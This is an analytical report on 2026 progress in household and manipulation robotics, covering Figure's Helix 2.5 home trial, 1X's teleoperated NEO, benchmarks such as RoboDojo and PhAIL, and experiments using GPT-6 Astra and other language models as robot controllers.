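Tidying had the lowest success rate mainly because it had the most parts. The same method gives about 89% for each towel and 91% for each pillow or side of the duvet, compared with 94% for each toy. These figures include any retries within the time limit and assume that all homes were equally difficult. If some were much harder than others, the average success rate per toy was somewhat below 94%.

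If the outcomes for each toy are independent, the robot would also leave exactly one toy behind in about 38% of attempts. Adding the 40% that succeed completely, it would leave at most one toy on the floor in nearly four attempts out of five, which many parents would accept. But Figure also counts an attempt as a failure if a person had to stop it for safety, and a safety stop is much more serious than a missed toy.

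### From 56% to dependable service

If a household wanted each of the three chores done once a day, a robot with the trial's success rates would complete all three on about one day in six, again assuming that the chores succeed or fail independently. To fail only once a month, or once in 90 chores, it would need a success rate of 98.9%.

For tidying, that means collecting each toy with a probability of about 99.92%. Failures per toy would have to fall about 80-fold, or roughly four more threefold reductions like the one from pretraining. Four such reductions by the end of 2031 are conceivable, but the trial provides evidence of only one, and it measured that one against a policy with no pretraining, which left plenty of room for improvement.

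Other roboticists quickly criticised the result, according to 极客公园. Tony Zhao, who runs the rival company Sunday Robotics, pointed out that the robot had failed almost half the time and argued that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability. Nikolai Ensslen, a co-founder of the robot motion-control company Synapticon, took Figure's numbers as proof that learning by imitation doesn't generalise, because he thinks a system that generalises works in a new place every time.

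Zhao's point is sound. Ensslen confuses two causes of failure, since a robot that fails 44% of the time in a strange home may fail just as often in a familiar one. Figure has some evidence for this. According to 腾讯科技, Helix 2.5 matched the success rate of Helix 02 with half as much task-specific data, even though Helix 02 had trained on data from the place where Figure tested it. This suggests that most of the failures came from the difficulty of the chores, not from the unfamiliar homes.

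The comparison isn't clean because the two policies also had different pretraining. A better test would be to fine-tune Helix 2.5 on data from some of the test homes and measure how much its success rate rose, much as Black and colleagues did with their control.

Zhao's own company, Sunday, has reported much higher reliability on a narrower task. Its ACT-2 policy folded clothes successfully in 778 of 785 autonomous attempts, or 99.1%. Each attempt involved one garment, while Figure's robot had to fold four towels in a row and put them all in a basket. Even so, Helix 2.5's 89% success rate per towel means it failed more than ten times as often per item. Some of that gap may come from having to walk and put the towels in the basket.

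智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes videos in which the robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels but tidied a room in about a minute and a half. When it failed to grasp the last item, it recovered by trying again from another angle. But its success rate for towels was 62%, so somebody would still have to check the result.

The trial was a company's test of its own product, but it was better designed than most developers' trials because Figure fixed the rules in advance, tested a comparison policy and published its failures as well as its successes. Figure also released about four hours of video, which would average 34 seconds for each of the 420 attempts, so the footage can cover only a fraction of them. Figure cautions that the result doesn't mean general-purpose humanoid robots are a solved problem.

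### NEO and its remote operators

The company 1X is taking a different route into homes by selling a robot that can't yet do most housework alone and using people to help it. Its humanoid, NEO, is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and has a soft body in a knitted suit. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month.

The first owners will get a robot that handles only basic tasks by itself, according to smartmania.cz's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, and 1X has blocked cooking altogether for now. For anything harder, the owner can book a session with a 1X employee in the United States, who wears a virtual-reality headset, sees through the robot's cameras and controls its movements. The owner must approve the connection by voice or phone, and lights on the robot's ears change colour while someone is connected. 1X promises to blur people in the video and lets owners declare rooms off limits to the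 robot.

Accounts differ on what counts as "basic." According to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*, NEO should be able to do a number of common household chores when it arrives. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* gives opening a door as an example and reports that the robot probably can't handle a task longer than 30 seconds on its own.

The best-known outside test supports the lower estimate, although it is more than a year old. The Wall Street Journal spent a day with NEO at 1X's headquarters in October 2025, and SlashGear reports that the robot did nothing autonomously. In what appears to be the same test, smartmania.cz reports that the robot took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher.

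A person controlled the robot throughout, so it had human judgement, and the delays must have come largely from its body and the remote-control system. A better policy would not automatically remove the body's limits. A year later, Helix 2.5 took less time per towel while working on its own, though with a different robot and an easier item to fold.

Remote sessions also produce training data. Bernt Børnich, the chief executive of 1X, describes a social contract in which early buyers share data from their homes so that the company can improve the robot. Sharing is optional, but if 1,000 customers agreed, 1X would have data from nearly ten times as many homes as the wheeled robots visited to collect data for π0.5. Black and colleagues found that training on a wider variety of homes improves transfer.

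Human help is expensive, however. If an operator cost 1X $20 an hour, one hour of help a day would come to about $600 a month, more than the subscription. The company can afford to offer this help widely only if customers rarely need it or the robot soon learns to do without it. Børnich has said that NEO will do most tasks autonomously before the end of 2026, though not very well at first.

Few if any customers have been able to check how 1X's robot does housework in their own homes. The company opened pre-orders in October 2025. A year later, Market Business News found that it was still taking them. American deliveries were due to start in 2026, with buyers receiving their robots before subscribers. *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (Компьютерра, 2026) has a headline about humanoids finally reaching people's apartments, but it describes a robot that is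 on sale and controlled by an operator in a headset. The factory in California is now producing robots, according to smartmania.cz, which still refers to the first owners in the future tense. Customers outside the United States will wait until at least 2027.

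## Robot-arm benchmarks: RoboDojo and PhAIL

Figure and Physical Intelligence each tested home robots on their own chores and under their own rules, so we can't tell from their results whose policy is better. A benchmark allows that comparison because every policy attempts the same tasks in the same conditions. RoboDojo and PhAIL, which both started in 2026, test robot arms at a fixed workstation. This work is easier than housework because the robot doesn't have to walk and everything it needs is within reach.

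### How RoboDojo works

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the University of Hong Kong, Berkeley, Tsinghua and other universities, with 42 tasks in simulation and 18 on real robots. The simulated tasks use one model of two-armed robot and fall into five categories. The table gives the best success rate in each category at launch in July 2026, and the rate for expert human operators who controlled the simulated arms with virtual-reality equipment.

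| Category | Tasks | What the robot must do | Best policy | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 12 | Cope with new backgrounds, lighting, clutter and objects | 9.3% | 87.8% |
| Precision | 8 | Make accurate movements, such as inserting tubes into narrow holes | 12.0% | 64.0% |
| Long-horizon | 8 | Complete a series of dependent steps, such as sorting several objects | 14.9% | 74.3% |
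| Memory | 6 | Use something it can no longer see, such as an object that has left on a conveyor | 12.1% | 74.3% |
| Open | 8 | Follow instructions that were absent from training but need familiar skills | 1.7% | 79.8% |

Developers receive about 20 hours of training data, with 100 demonstrations for each of 34 tasks and none for the open tasks. At launch, Chen and colleagues trained most policies three times and ran each version 50 times per task, for a total of 6,300 attempts per policy. The overall success rate is the average of the success rates in the five categories, so the six memory tasks together count as much as the twelve generalisation tasks.

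The 18 real-world tasks include hanging mugs, inserting a charger and capping a pen. Three models of two-armed robot each perform six of the tasks, with ten attempts per task. Before every attempt, staff arrange the objects on the table to match a stored image of the starting layout. Three evaluators then score the attempt without knowing which policy produced it.

The organisers also try to prevent cheating. No company takes part in the official evaluation. A policy gets a verified place on the leaderboard only if it passes a check on hidden layouts and its developer releases the trained model and code. But the layouts for the main test are public, so developers can still tune their policies to them.

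### Specialised policies since July

The best of the 30 policies at launch, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, had an overall success rate of 8.8% in simulation, compared with 76% for the human operators. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 ranked third by average score, with a 6.9% success rate. Changes of scene accounted for much of the poor performance. On the generalisation tasks, Hy-Embodied's partial-credit score fell from 22.0 in standard scenes to 1.6 in randomised ones.

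Results on real arms were about as poor. Of the ten policies that Chen and colleagues tested, π0.5 did best, with about 23 successes in 180 attempts (12.8%), while human operators succeeded every time. π0.5 succeeded 21.7% of the time on one model of robot and 3.3% on another, although the two robots had different tasks.

Scores in simulation then rose quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Specialised policy | Success rate in simulation |
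|---|---|---|
| 3 July | Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 8.8% |
| Late August | DM0.5 | 19.3% |
| 15 September | PatchWAM | 23.6% |
| October | VPP2 | 32.3% |

The August figure comes from the Liangjiang New Area Government's *Liangjiang company tops RoboDojo benchmark for embodied AI* (2026), the September figure from *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026), and the October figure from Guo, Yan and colleagues' *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026). Chen and colleagues found that repeating a simulated evaluation on different graphics cards changed the overall success rate by at most half a percentage point, which is too little to explain the rise.

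It probably overstates how much the policies improved, though. The benchmark's organisers trained all the policies in the July results, whereas the later results came from developers who had time to adapt their own policies to the test. DM0, made by the Chinese company Dexmal, scored 0.05% in July. Less than two months later, its successor, DM0.5, scored 19.3%. Dexmal had upgraded the model in several ways, but such a large jump in so little time suggests that DM0 had been poorly adapted to the benchmark.

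VPP2 outperformed π0.5 by a smaller ratio on a real robot than in simulation. Guo and colleagues trained both models on the same data, then tested them on a real robot in ten categories of task without further training. VPP2 succeeded 58.5% of the time and π0.5 40.0%, a ratio of about 1.5. In RoboDojo's simulation, where VPP2 had trained for the benchmark, its success rate was nearly five times π0.5's launch score. The tasks differed, and low scores leave more room for large ratios, but some of the simulated gain must come from training for the benchmark.

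*RoboDawn*, the system in *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026), also scored well without training on RoboDojo's tasks, reaching 35.7%. With a single demonstration, its success rate was 47.2% when it could issue 240 commands per attempt, but only 31.2% when it could issue 60.

RoboDojo now has a separate track for systems in which a language model, such as GPT-6 Astra, controls the robot. Some of these systems use a specialised policy as a tool, so the two approaches are already merging. *HexaShell* (2026) lists one that directs a world-action model, GO-3 Nano Preview, among the top three entries on 30 October. In November, *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) reported an official score of 84.4% for an agent-based system, compared with 76% for the human operators.

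Given that result, RoboDojo's simulated tasks, which looked far too hard in July, may not distinguish the best systems for much longer. The result doesn't mean robots now handle objects better than people, because the human operators had to control simulated arms through virtual-reality equipment. They succeeded in only 64% of precision attempts that way, but never failed with real arms.

### How PhAIL measures speed and reliability

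A system can score high on RoboDojo even if it works slowly. The simulator can pause while a language model runs, as *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) explains for its own system, so the model's computation takes no simulated time. A factory can't pause time this way, and PhAIL (Physical AI Leaderboard) tests systems on a real arm in real time.

Positronic Robotics launched PhAIL in March 2026 to measure robots by metrics that factories use, such as units per hour and time between failures, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) describes the test, in which an arm with a two-fingered gripper moves wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. The policies were trained on these same four objects, so the benchmark doesn't test transfer to new ones. Policies run in random order within a session, and the operators don't know which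 one is running. For the human baseline, a person teleoperates the same arm.

The main score combines speed and reliability. For each object, let F(t) be the share of items that the robot places within t seconds. The average time per item, with a cap of 240 seconds, is

T = ∫₀²⁴⁰ (1 − F(t)) dt.

An item that the robot drops and never recovers counts as the full 240 seconds. If a robot places every item in 20 seconds, T is 20 seconds. If it loses one item in ten, T rises to 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 240 = 42 seconds, which makes it look less than half as fast. The score is the human's T divided by the policy's, averaged over the four objects.

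In May 2026, the best of four policies took about seven times as long per item as the human operator. The data didn't show which of the top two, π0.5 or NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, was better. The ranking of the others depended on the measure. ACT, a 2023 policy design, came third on the main score but first on the probability of placing a given item faster than the human.

### A faster arm that fails more often

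With a faster policy, a factory would have to decide how many extra failures to accept in return for speed. For example, a policy might complete 3 tasks a minute with a 75% success rate, while a human operator steering the same arm completes 2 a minute with a 95% success rate.

This hypothetical policy completes 1.5 times as many tasks as the human, but PhAIL's main score could rank it lower. If every failure permanently lost the item, PhAIL would count each one as four minutes, and the policy would score about 55% of the human's speed.

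The policy fails on 25% of its attempts, compared with 5% for the human operator. Because it also makes more attempts, it fails 60 times an hour, while the operator fails about 6 times. Each hour, the policy completes 60 more tasks than the operator and has about 54 more failures. Ignoring the operator's wages, using the policy is worthwhile only if a failure costs less than about 1.1 times the value of a completed task.

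If each failure stops the arm until someone clears the problem, the policy loses its advantage once clearing takes more than about 36 seconds. A factory could accept the faster arm if the items are sturdy, a sensor catches each failure and the robot can try again, but it would refuse the arm if a dropped part could jam a machine or reach a customer unnoticed.

Wages can change the answer, because a teleoperated arm needs a full-time operator. If an attendant could clear a failure in 10 seconds, one person could look after four autonomous arms that together complete about ten tasks a minute, before allowing for queues, while an operator steering one arm completes about two. But most factories wouldn't choose between those options. A worker picking by hand would probably be much faster than someone steering a gripper remotely, so a robot could beat PhAIL's human baseline and still be much slower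 than a warehouse worker.

Factories also want evidence from their own sites. In R&D World's *NVIDIA-backed robotics startup RLWRLD targets dexterous labor worth trillions with RLDX-1*, NVIDIA's Amit Goel calls a top benchmark position "necessary but not sufficient to get to production". He says a deployment also needs a team at the site, knowledge of the industry and data from the customer.

### Saturation and the LIBERO family

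LIBERO, a simulated benchmark from 2023, is saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer separate good policies from better ones. It covers changes in layout, objects and goals as well as longer tasks, and the top score on the tracking site Wizwand is 99.4%. Halving the failure rate adds 20 points to a score of 60% but only half a point to a score of 99%, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

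A high score on a saturated benchmark is also a poor guide to performance on harder ones. ACE Robotics (2026) lists Fast-WAM, a world-action model, at 91.8% on RoboTwin 2.0, an earlier benchmark of two-armed tasks. In July, the same model scored 2.0% on RoboDojo, which has more varied tasks and up to 25 distracting objects in a scene, compared with at most 10 in RoboTwin 2.0.

LIBERO-Plus is a harder version of LIBERO that varies seven things, including the camera angle, lighting, wording of instructions and layout. The leading models have similar scores here too. ACE Robotics reported in June 2026 that its Kairos model led with 89.0% and the next four models scored between 84.8% and 88.0%.

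The same company put π0.5 at 85.7%, while *An Action Is Worth One Patch* lists it at 77.4%. This 8.3-point gap between two results for the same policy is about twice the gap between first and fifth place. Differences in fine-tuning could explain it, and if they do, small differences in rank are meaningless.

LIBERO-Plus is more useful for finding out what makes a policy fail. In the lower set of results, π0.5 scored 97.3% under changed lighting but 41.7% when the robot was changed. Another variant, LIBERO-Pro, remains difficult even after training for it. Guo and colleagues report scores of 45.0% for VPP2 and 11.0% for its strongest rival.

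### Training data that resembles the test

High scores can also come from training data that closely resembles the test. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* points out that most simulated benchmarks draw their training and test data from the same visual source. A policy fine-tuned and tested in the same simulator can do well by memorising the setup. RoboDojo shares this problem except in its open tasks and randomised scenes, where the launch policies did worst.

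Removing the exact task from the training data doesn't fully solve the problem. Physical Intelligence presented its π0.7 model loading a sweet potato into an air fryer as a new combination of familiar skills. The company had found only two episodes in its data of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some from a public dataset. The Decoder found that the public footage showed a robot arm opening an air-fryer drawer and placing a bottle inside, which is nearly the same task. Physical Intelligence concedes that with such a large dataset, nobody can be certain which tasks are new. The demonstration is still evidence of transfer to a different robot and object, but the task was much closer to the training data than the company's description suggests.

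### Why robotics has no single trend line

Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* explains that language models are easier to track because their main developers all aim for coding and agentic work. Scores on different tests therefore rise together, and researchers can combine them into one index. Robot companies train their models for particular jobs, and a buyer can learn little about how well a model stacks blocks from how well it folds shirts.

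Rankings can therefore reverse from one benchmark to another. In January 2026, Spirit AI's Spirit v1.5 led RoboChallenge, a set of 30 tasks on real robots, with a success rate of 50.3%, according to Xinhua's *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark* (2026). It was ahead of π0.5. On RoboDojo's real arms in July, Spirit v1.5 succeeded in about 1 of 180 attempts and π0.5 in about 23. Harder tasks would explain the low scores but not the reversed order. Perhaps Spirit AI had tuned its policy carefully for RoboChallenge, while RoboDojo's organisers used a more generic training recipe.

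Benchmarks also have few tasks, so the choice of tasks can strongly affect the rankings. GPT-6 Astra briefly led RoboDojo because enough of the 42 tasks needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. Understanding Robots notes that another model might have come first if there had been a couple more tasks of the kind Astra was bad at. Independent tests on real hardware have even fewer tasks, with 18 in RoboDojo and six in the evaluator Robocurve's tests.

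Small numbers of trials add to the problem. Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 recent papers on vision-language-action models and found that none gave a confidence interval. Automatic scoring would reduce the work each trial takes, but it isn't yet reliable. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 13 AI judges on whether they could tell if a robot had succeeded. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5.

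The largest gap in the evidence concerns closed American models, such as Generalist AI's GEN-1.5, Dyna's DYNA-2 and Skild AI's S1. Almost all American entries on leaderboards like RoboDojo come from organisations that release their models openly, such as NVIDIA and the Allen Institute for AI. The main exception is π0.5, which Physical Intelligence released in 2025.

RoboDojo's rules give these companies little reason to take part. A company can keep its model on its own server during the test, but it must release the model to get a verified place. The public evidence therefore can't show whether the leading models on RoboDojo are well behind the best robots or whether the closed models would do just as badly on unfamiliar tasks.

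Developers partly fill the gap with their own comparisons. R&D World reports that the startup RLWRLD claims an 86.8% success rate for its RLDX-1 on humanoid manipulation tasks, against roughly 40% for π0.5 and GR00T N1.6. Like Spirit AI's lead in January, this lead may not hold on a test the developer hasn't prepared for.

### RoboArena and RoboLab

*RoboArena* (2025), from Berkeley, Stanford and several other institutions, tries to get broader evidence by collecting comparisons of policies from evaluators in many places instead of building a standard set of tasks. This brings in far more variety than one laboratory could supply. The results feed into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a policy gains more for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. However, a rating shows only which policy tends to do better, so two policies that fail most of the time can be far apart in the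 rankings.

An open benchmark can also be manipulated. In June, Pertsch (2026) said in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* that the maintainers had seen some evidence of manipulation over the preceding weeks and had taken steps to protect the benchmark.

NVIDIA's RoboLab is a simulated benchmark of 120 tasks, designed to avoid both saturation and overlap with the training data. Users can create a new task by placing objects in a scene and writing an instruction, and AI agents can help. Policies' success rates still differ clearly on the current tasks. NVIDIA reports that in one group of 420 attempts, π0 succeeded 27 times and its variant π0-FAST 98 times.

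NVIDIA also reports that RoboLab's rankings correlate strongly with RoboArena's. If that continues to hold, researchers could compare policies in simulation and use real robots only to check the results. But the success rates may still differ, so RoboLab can't yet predict how often a policy will work on a real arm. The company also develops some of the policies on the leaderboard, and it is revising how other developers submit theirs.

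Cost remains an obstacle to all these projects. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, whose author briefly ran a robotics competition, notes that someone has to pay for either large-scale simulation or real hardware. The tasks must also be hard enough to remain useful but easy enough for entrants to see progress. The best score on RoboDojo's simulated tasks rose from 8.8% to above the human operators' score in about four months, so a benchmark meant to track progress until 2031 will need a steady supply of harder tasks and a way to compare each new set with the last.

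## Language models as robot controllers

The agent-based systems that overtook specialised policies on RoboDojo in autumn 2026 use general-purpose language models not designed for robots. Researchers had connected such models to robots for years, but mostly as planners. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes SayCan, a Google system from 2022, in which a language model broke a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps like fetching a rag. Other software had to produce the movements, which turned out to be harder than planning.

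Newer models can choose the movements themselves. Their performance depends on the harness, which can have them do anything from controlling each motor directly to supervising a pretrained policy.

### From camera images to a movement

In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to RoboDojo's simulated two-armed robot soon after the model's release in September. At each turn, Astra receives three camera images, the current positions of both grippers and the number of steps left. It replies with a target for one or both grippers, giving a position in metres, an angle in degrees and how far to open. Conventional software checks that the arm can reach the target, plans a path and sends commands to the joints 25 times a second. Astra then receives new images and a measurement of how far the gripper ended up from the target.

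The harness gives Astra no depth measurements or object coordinates, so Astra has to judge distances from the pictures. The harness also has no ready-made command for grasping. Astra can make up to 100 calls in one attempt.

Astra can correct mistakes because it gets new images after every movement. Zhang and colleagues tested this on eight layouts in which it had previously picked up the right object. It still succeeded in three of the eight when they displaced every movement at random by an average of 10 centimetres, and in six when they mirrored left and right in every image.

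In other harnesses, the language model writes a program that controls the robot. The program can react much faster than the model because it doesn't have to wait for another call to the model. In a separate simulated test, Astra wrote a piano-playing program that sent new commands to two robot hands 20 times a second.

### GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo

Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 attempts across RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks, with no training on them. That put it ahead of all 40 specialised policies then on the leaderboard. The best of those, DM0.5, led in three of the five categories.

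| Category | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 0.0% |
| Long-horizon | 8.3% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 1.7% |
| Open | 31.0% | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 0.9% |

Astra came first because of the open tasks. Without them, DM0.5 would have led by 23.7% to 20.4%. Astra's instructions also described each task and how it was scored, which was help the specialised policies didn't have.

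The results for individual tasks were even more uneven. Astra completed the number-tile task 60% of the time, while no specialised policy exceeded 5%. Astra never inserted tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did 59% of the time.

Knowledge of a task was often not enough to complete it. Astra scored zero at tic-tac-toe, although it can surely state the rules, while the best specialised policy succeeded in 59% of attempts. In a task based on mahjong, Astra could pick out the correct tile but never completed the task. But on folding clothes, its partial-credit score was 76, compared with 58 for the best of the four leading specialised policies. Folding tolerates errors of about a centimetre much better than inserting a tube does.

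Zhang and colleagues also tested whether examples helped Astra. On 340 matched attempts, its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when its instructions included images and gripper positions from a successful run, and to 12.9% when they included a written description of one. The examples may not have helped because Astra could already choose the right actions but failed to carry them out precisely. It may also have copied positions that were wrong for the new layout.

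The team also tried Astra on real robot arms, but stopped after it repeatedly made unsafe movements. Some of these damaged the hardware, but nobody was hurt.

### The same model with a different harness

In November, the evaluator Robocurve got much better results on real robot arms with a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The model's average score was 66% with the original harness and rose to 97% when Robocurve changed the harness but kept the same model.

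These were the six easiest of 18 tasks. The 97% score includes partial credit, so it is not a success rate. The model was less reliable at capping a pen, which requires precise alignment. It succeeded in 12 of 20 trials (60%, with a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of about 36% to 81%).

In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes a task in which robot arms had to stand three bottles upright. The new harness let the model adjust the speed of movements and send several commands in a single response. The old and new harnesses had the same limit on calls to the model.

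| Bottle task | Original harness | Modified harness |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average AI cost per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

If the harness made no difference, a gap in successes this large would occur about 3% of the time. Half of the attempts with the original harness failed, so each success cost about $329, or 26 times as much as with the new harness.

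Even the improved system is far too expensive for ordinary work. At four minutes per attempt, standing bottles upright would cost about $190 an hour in AI charges, while a remote operator paid $20 an hour would probably do it faster. Specialised policies are also much quicker at simple jobs. Understanding Robots reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 took seven minutes to uncover a bowl and put a block in it, which takes a specialised policy about seven seconds.

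Other tests confirm that the harness matters, though they were in simulation. On NVIDIA's RoboLab, GPT-6 Astra has had at least four different success rates:

| Set-up for GPT-6 Astra | Success rate on RoboLab |
|---|---|
| Standard budget | 57.1% |
| NVIDIA's direct control | 66.3% |
| Ten times the standard budget | 69.2% |
| NVIDIA's version running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 74.8% |

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports the two results that differ by budget, and unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) reports the others. Astra scored higher with every set-up than the best specialised model on the leaderboard, which scored 51.0%.

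Raising the success rate by the last few percentage points was expensive. NVIDIA's direct version cost $1.96 per success, while the Codex version cost $36.40. Over 100 attempts, the Codex version would have 8.5 more successes and cost about $2,600 more, or roughly $305 for each extra success.

A small change can have a large effect if it supplies information that the model lacks. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several language models a cursor that they could move over the gripper's camera image to find out which object was under it and how far away that object was. The cursor raised the success rate of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on ten simulated tasks from 6% to 32%. Full depth maps, which contain much more information, hardly helped.

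### A simulated humanoid

Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, published a harder test in late November. Nine language models wrote code to control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands, in ten household and industrial tasks. A separate controller kept the robot balanced. Each model had five practice runs per task, after which it could save instructions for itself. It then attempted the task in unfamiliar room layouts and lighting.

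GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 attempts. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. Astra also got full marks for playing a toy piano, using an abacus and completing a conveyor task. If full marks means ten successes in ten attempts, those four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes.

No model put any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models together placed five dishes in the rack. Laurente-Ticong reports that grasping was a persistent problem. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had squeezed it between its palms rather than closing its fingers around it. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once after being told it was fragile.

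Rivière and Denain found the same gap between navigation and manipulation in February, with quite different robots. But the humanoid test doesn't separate the model's weaknesses from those of the hand and the harness. A person controlling the same simulated hand might also struggle to load a dishwasher.

### Amelia Michael's argument for a sudden jump

Amelia Michael, a research fellow at the Center for Technology & Statecraft, argues that progress in general-purpose AI could speed up robotics abruptly. The Foundation for American Innovation published the argument in *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* on 17 August 2026, about two weeks before Astra's release.

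Michael begins by observing that better language models had done little for robots. Many policies contain a small vision-language model that interprets the instruction and recognises objects. The one in π0 has about 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than the most capable models. It is already good enough for that job, so replacing it with a more capable one doesn't improve the robot's movements. Robotics companies have therefore had to advance mainly by collecting more robot data.

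Above some level of ability, frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) could advance robotics in two ways. They could control robots, either directly or by calling on a smaller, faster policy for each movement. They could also improve how developers train robot policies, by building more realistic simulators, working out movements from ordinary video or inventing better methods. Neither would necessarily require much new robot data, so if either worked, a forecast based on the growth of that data would underestimate the pace of progress.

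Michael isn't certain of this. Robots may need data that people can collect only by slow teleoperation, and coding agents had not yet dramatically sped up robotics. Specialised policies might also become very good before frontier models make much difference.

### Direct control by a frontier model

The evidence for the first route became much stronger within weeks. On RoboDojo, Astra's success rate was about 25 times that of GPT-5.5 with the same harness. Robocurve's co-founder told Understanding Robots that success at placing a block in a bowl rose from 5% with Anthropic's Fable 5 to 95% with Astra. On the simulated humanoid, GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 out of 100 with partial credit, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, scored 71.0.

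Astra has also done well at tasks that require memory, such as counting or keeping track of a hidden object. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports a 92.1% success rate over 800 simulated attempts. The best specialised policy on the leaderboard scored 60.8%, and people scored 90.5%, though they used a different interface. A system that used Astra only as a planner had a reported success rate of 79.1%, so having Astra choose the movements directly was not a disadvantage here.

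Isola (2026) points out in *Robot-Use Agents* that control by language models could also spread quickly. A specialised policy usually has to be adapted to each type of robot, whereas a language model in a data centre could control any robot with an internet connection and suitable software. Existing robots could become more capable without new sensors or processors.

OpenAI seems to have reached a similar view. According to unwire.hk, its researchers began 2026 thinking that video models were the best basis for robotics, then found that they could use general models such as Astra directly. The company has since closed its robotics team and moved the researchers into its main research group. OpenAI was also under pressure to cut costs, so the reorganisation is only modest evidence that the approach works.

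Precision is the main reason for doubt. Astra scored 4% on RoboDojo's precision tasks, compared with 20% for the leading specialised policy in that category, and capping a pen was still unreliable after Robocurve's improvements. Zhang and colleagues saw Astra lift objects to the wrong height, approach from the wrong angle and correct its movements too late. They couldn't tell whether it lacked physical knowledge, misjudged what it saw or needed a better interface. A better harness could fix an interface problem fairly quickly, and perhaps some of the errors in judging what it saw.

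Contact forces are a related problem, because camera images show them only indirectly. But force sensors may not be essential. Scientific American reports that the camera-only robots in the Robot Olympics could spread peanut butter. Those robots learned from hundreds of demonstrations, however, and there is little sign yet that a language model can learn such skills from an example in its instructions.

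Language models respond too slowly to control robots directly in some jobs. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot requires about 83 commands a second, while language models managed 0.2 to 0.4 in July 2026, so they would need to be at least 200 times faster. Objects that move by themselves are also difficult, and Zhang and colleagues describe Astra failing to grasp an item on a moving conveyor. A slow controller can still succeed when nothing moves until the robot touches it, but it wastes time. NVIDIA's direct version of Astra averaged 18.6 seconds per call to the model.

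The model can avoid much of this delay by writing code or sending several commands at once, as in the bottle task. This works well when the model can predict what will happen next. But if a bottle tips over halfway through a series of commands, the robot carries on unless somebody has written code to detect it. A robot that depends on a data centre also needs an onboard system to keep it safe when the connection fails.

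For these reasons, a language model that supervises a fast policy looks more practical than one that controls every movement. Michael considers this the more likely version of the first route. In July, on familiar tasks, every language model that Berman and colleagues tested did worse with a specialised policy than the policy did alone, often because the model overruled good movements. However, several of the models had some success on three new tasks that the policy could never do alone. By late October, such a combination was among the top three agent-based entries on RoboDojo.

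### AI help with training

There is less evidence for Michael's second route. The best example is NVIDIA's ENPIRE, whose coding agents taught robots to insert graphics cards. HotHardware's *NVIDIA AI Robots Learn To Install Graphics Cards Without Human Help* reports that a single agent took nearly five hours to master a task, while eight in parallel took about two. An engineer might need days for the same work, so this could speed up deployment considerably.

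But ENPIRE still learns from trials on real arms, so it doesn't avoid the need for real-world experience in the way Michael describes. Eight agents were only about 2.5 times as fast as one. Robots sometimes stood idle while the agents fixed code or waited for a model to respond.

Berman and colleagues tested a simulation-only version of this route. They gave language models a graphics processor and four hours to train policies for legged robots. Newer models generally trained better policies, but the tasks were basic, such as standing and balancing. A much stronger result would be a policy that learned to handle objects in an AI-built simulator and then worked on a real robot without further training, and both ENPIRE and the tests at Anthropic fall far short of that.

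### What a trend line would have missed

RoboDojo shows that a forecast based on specialised policies can be far too low. Their best simulated success rate rose from July to October, and extending that trend by another month would give roughly 40% if progress were linear, or nearly 50% if it were exponential. The agent-based system that overtook the human operators in November scored 84.4%.

Robocurve's experiment is more worrying for forecasters, because even someone extrapolating from the trend in language models would have missed the change. The model and the allowance of calls stayed the same. A forecaster who had seen only the original results would have concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra stood the bottles up half the time at a cost of $164 per attempt, when both numbers depended mostly on the harness.

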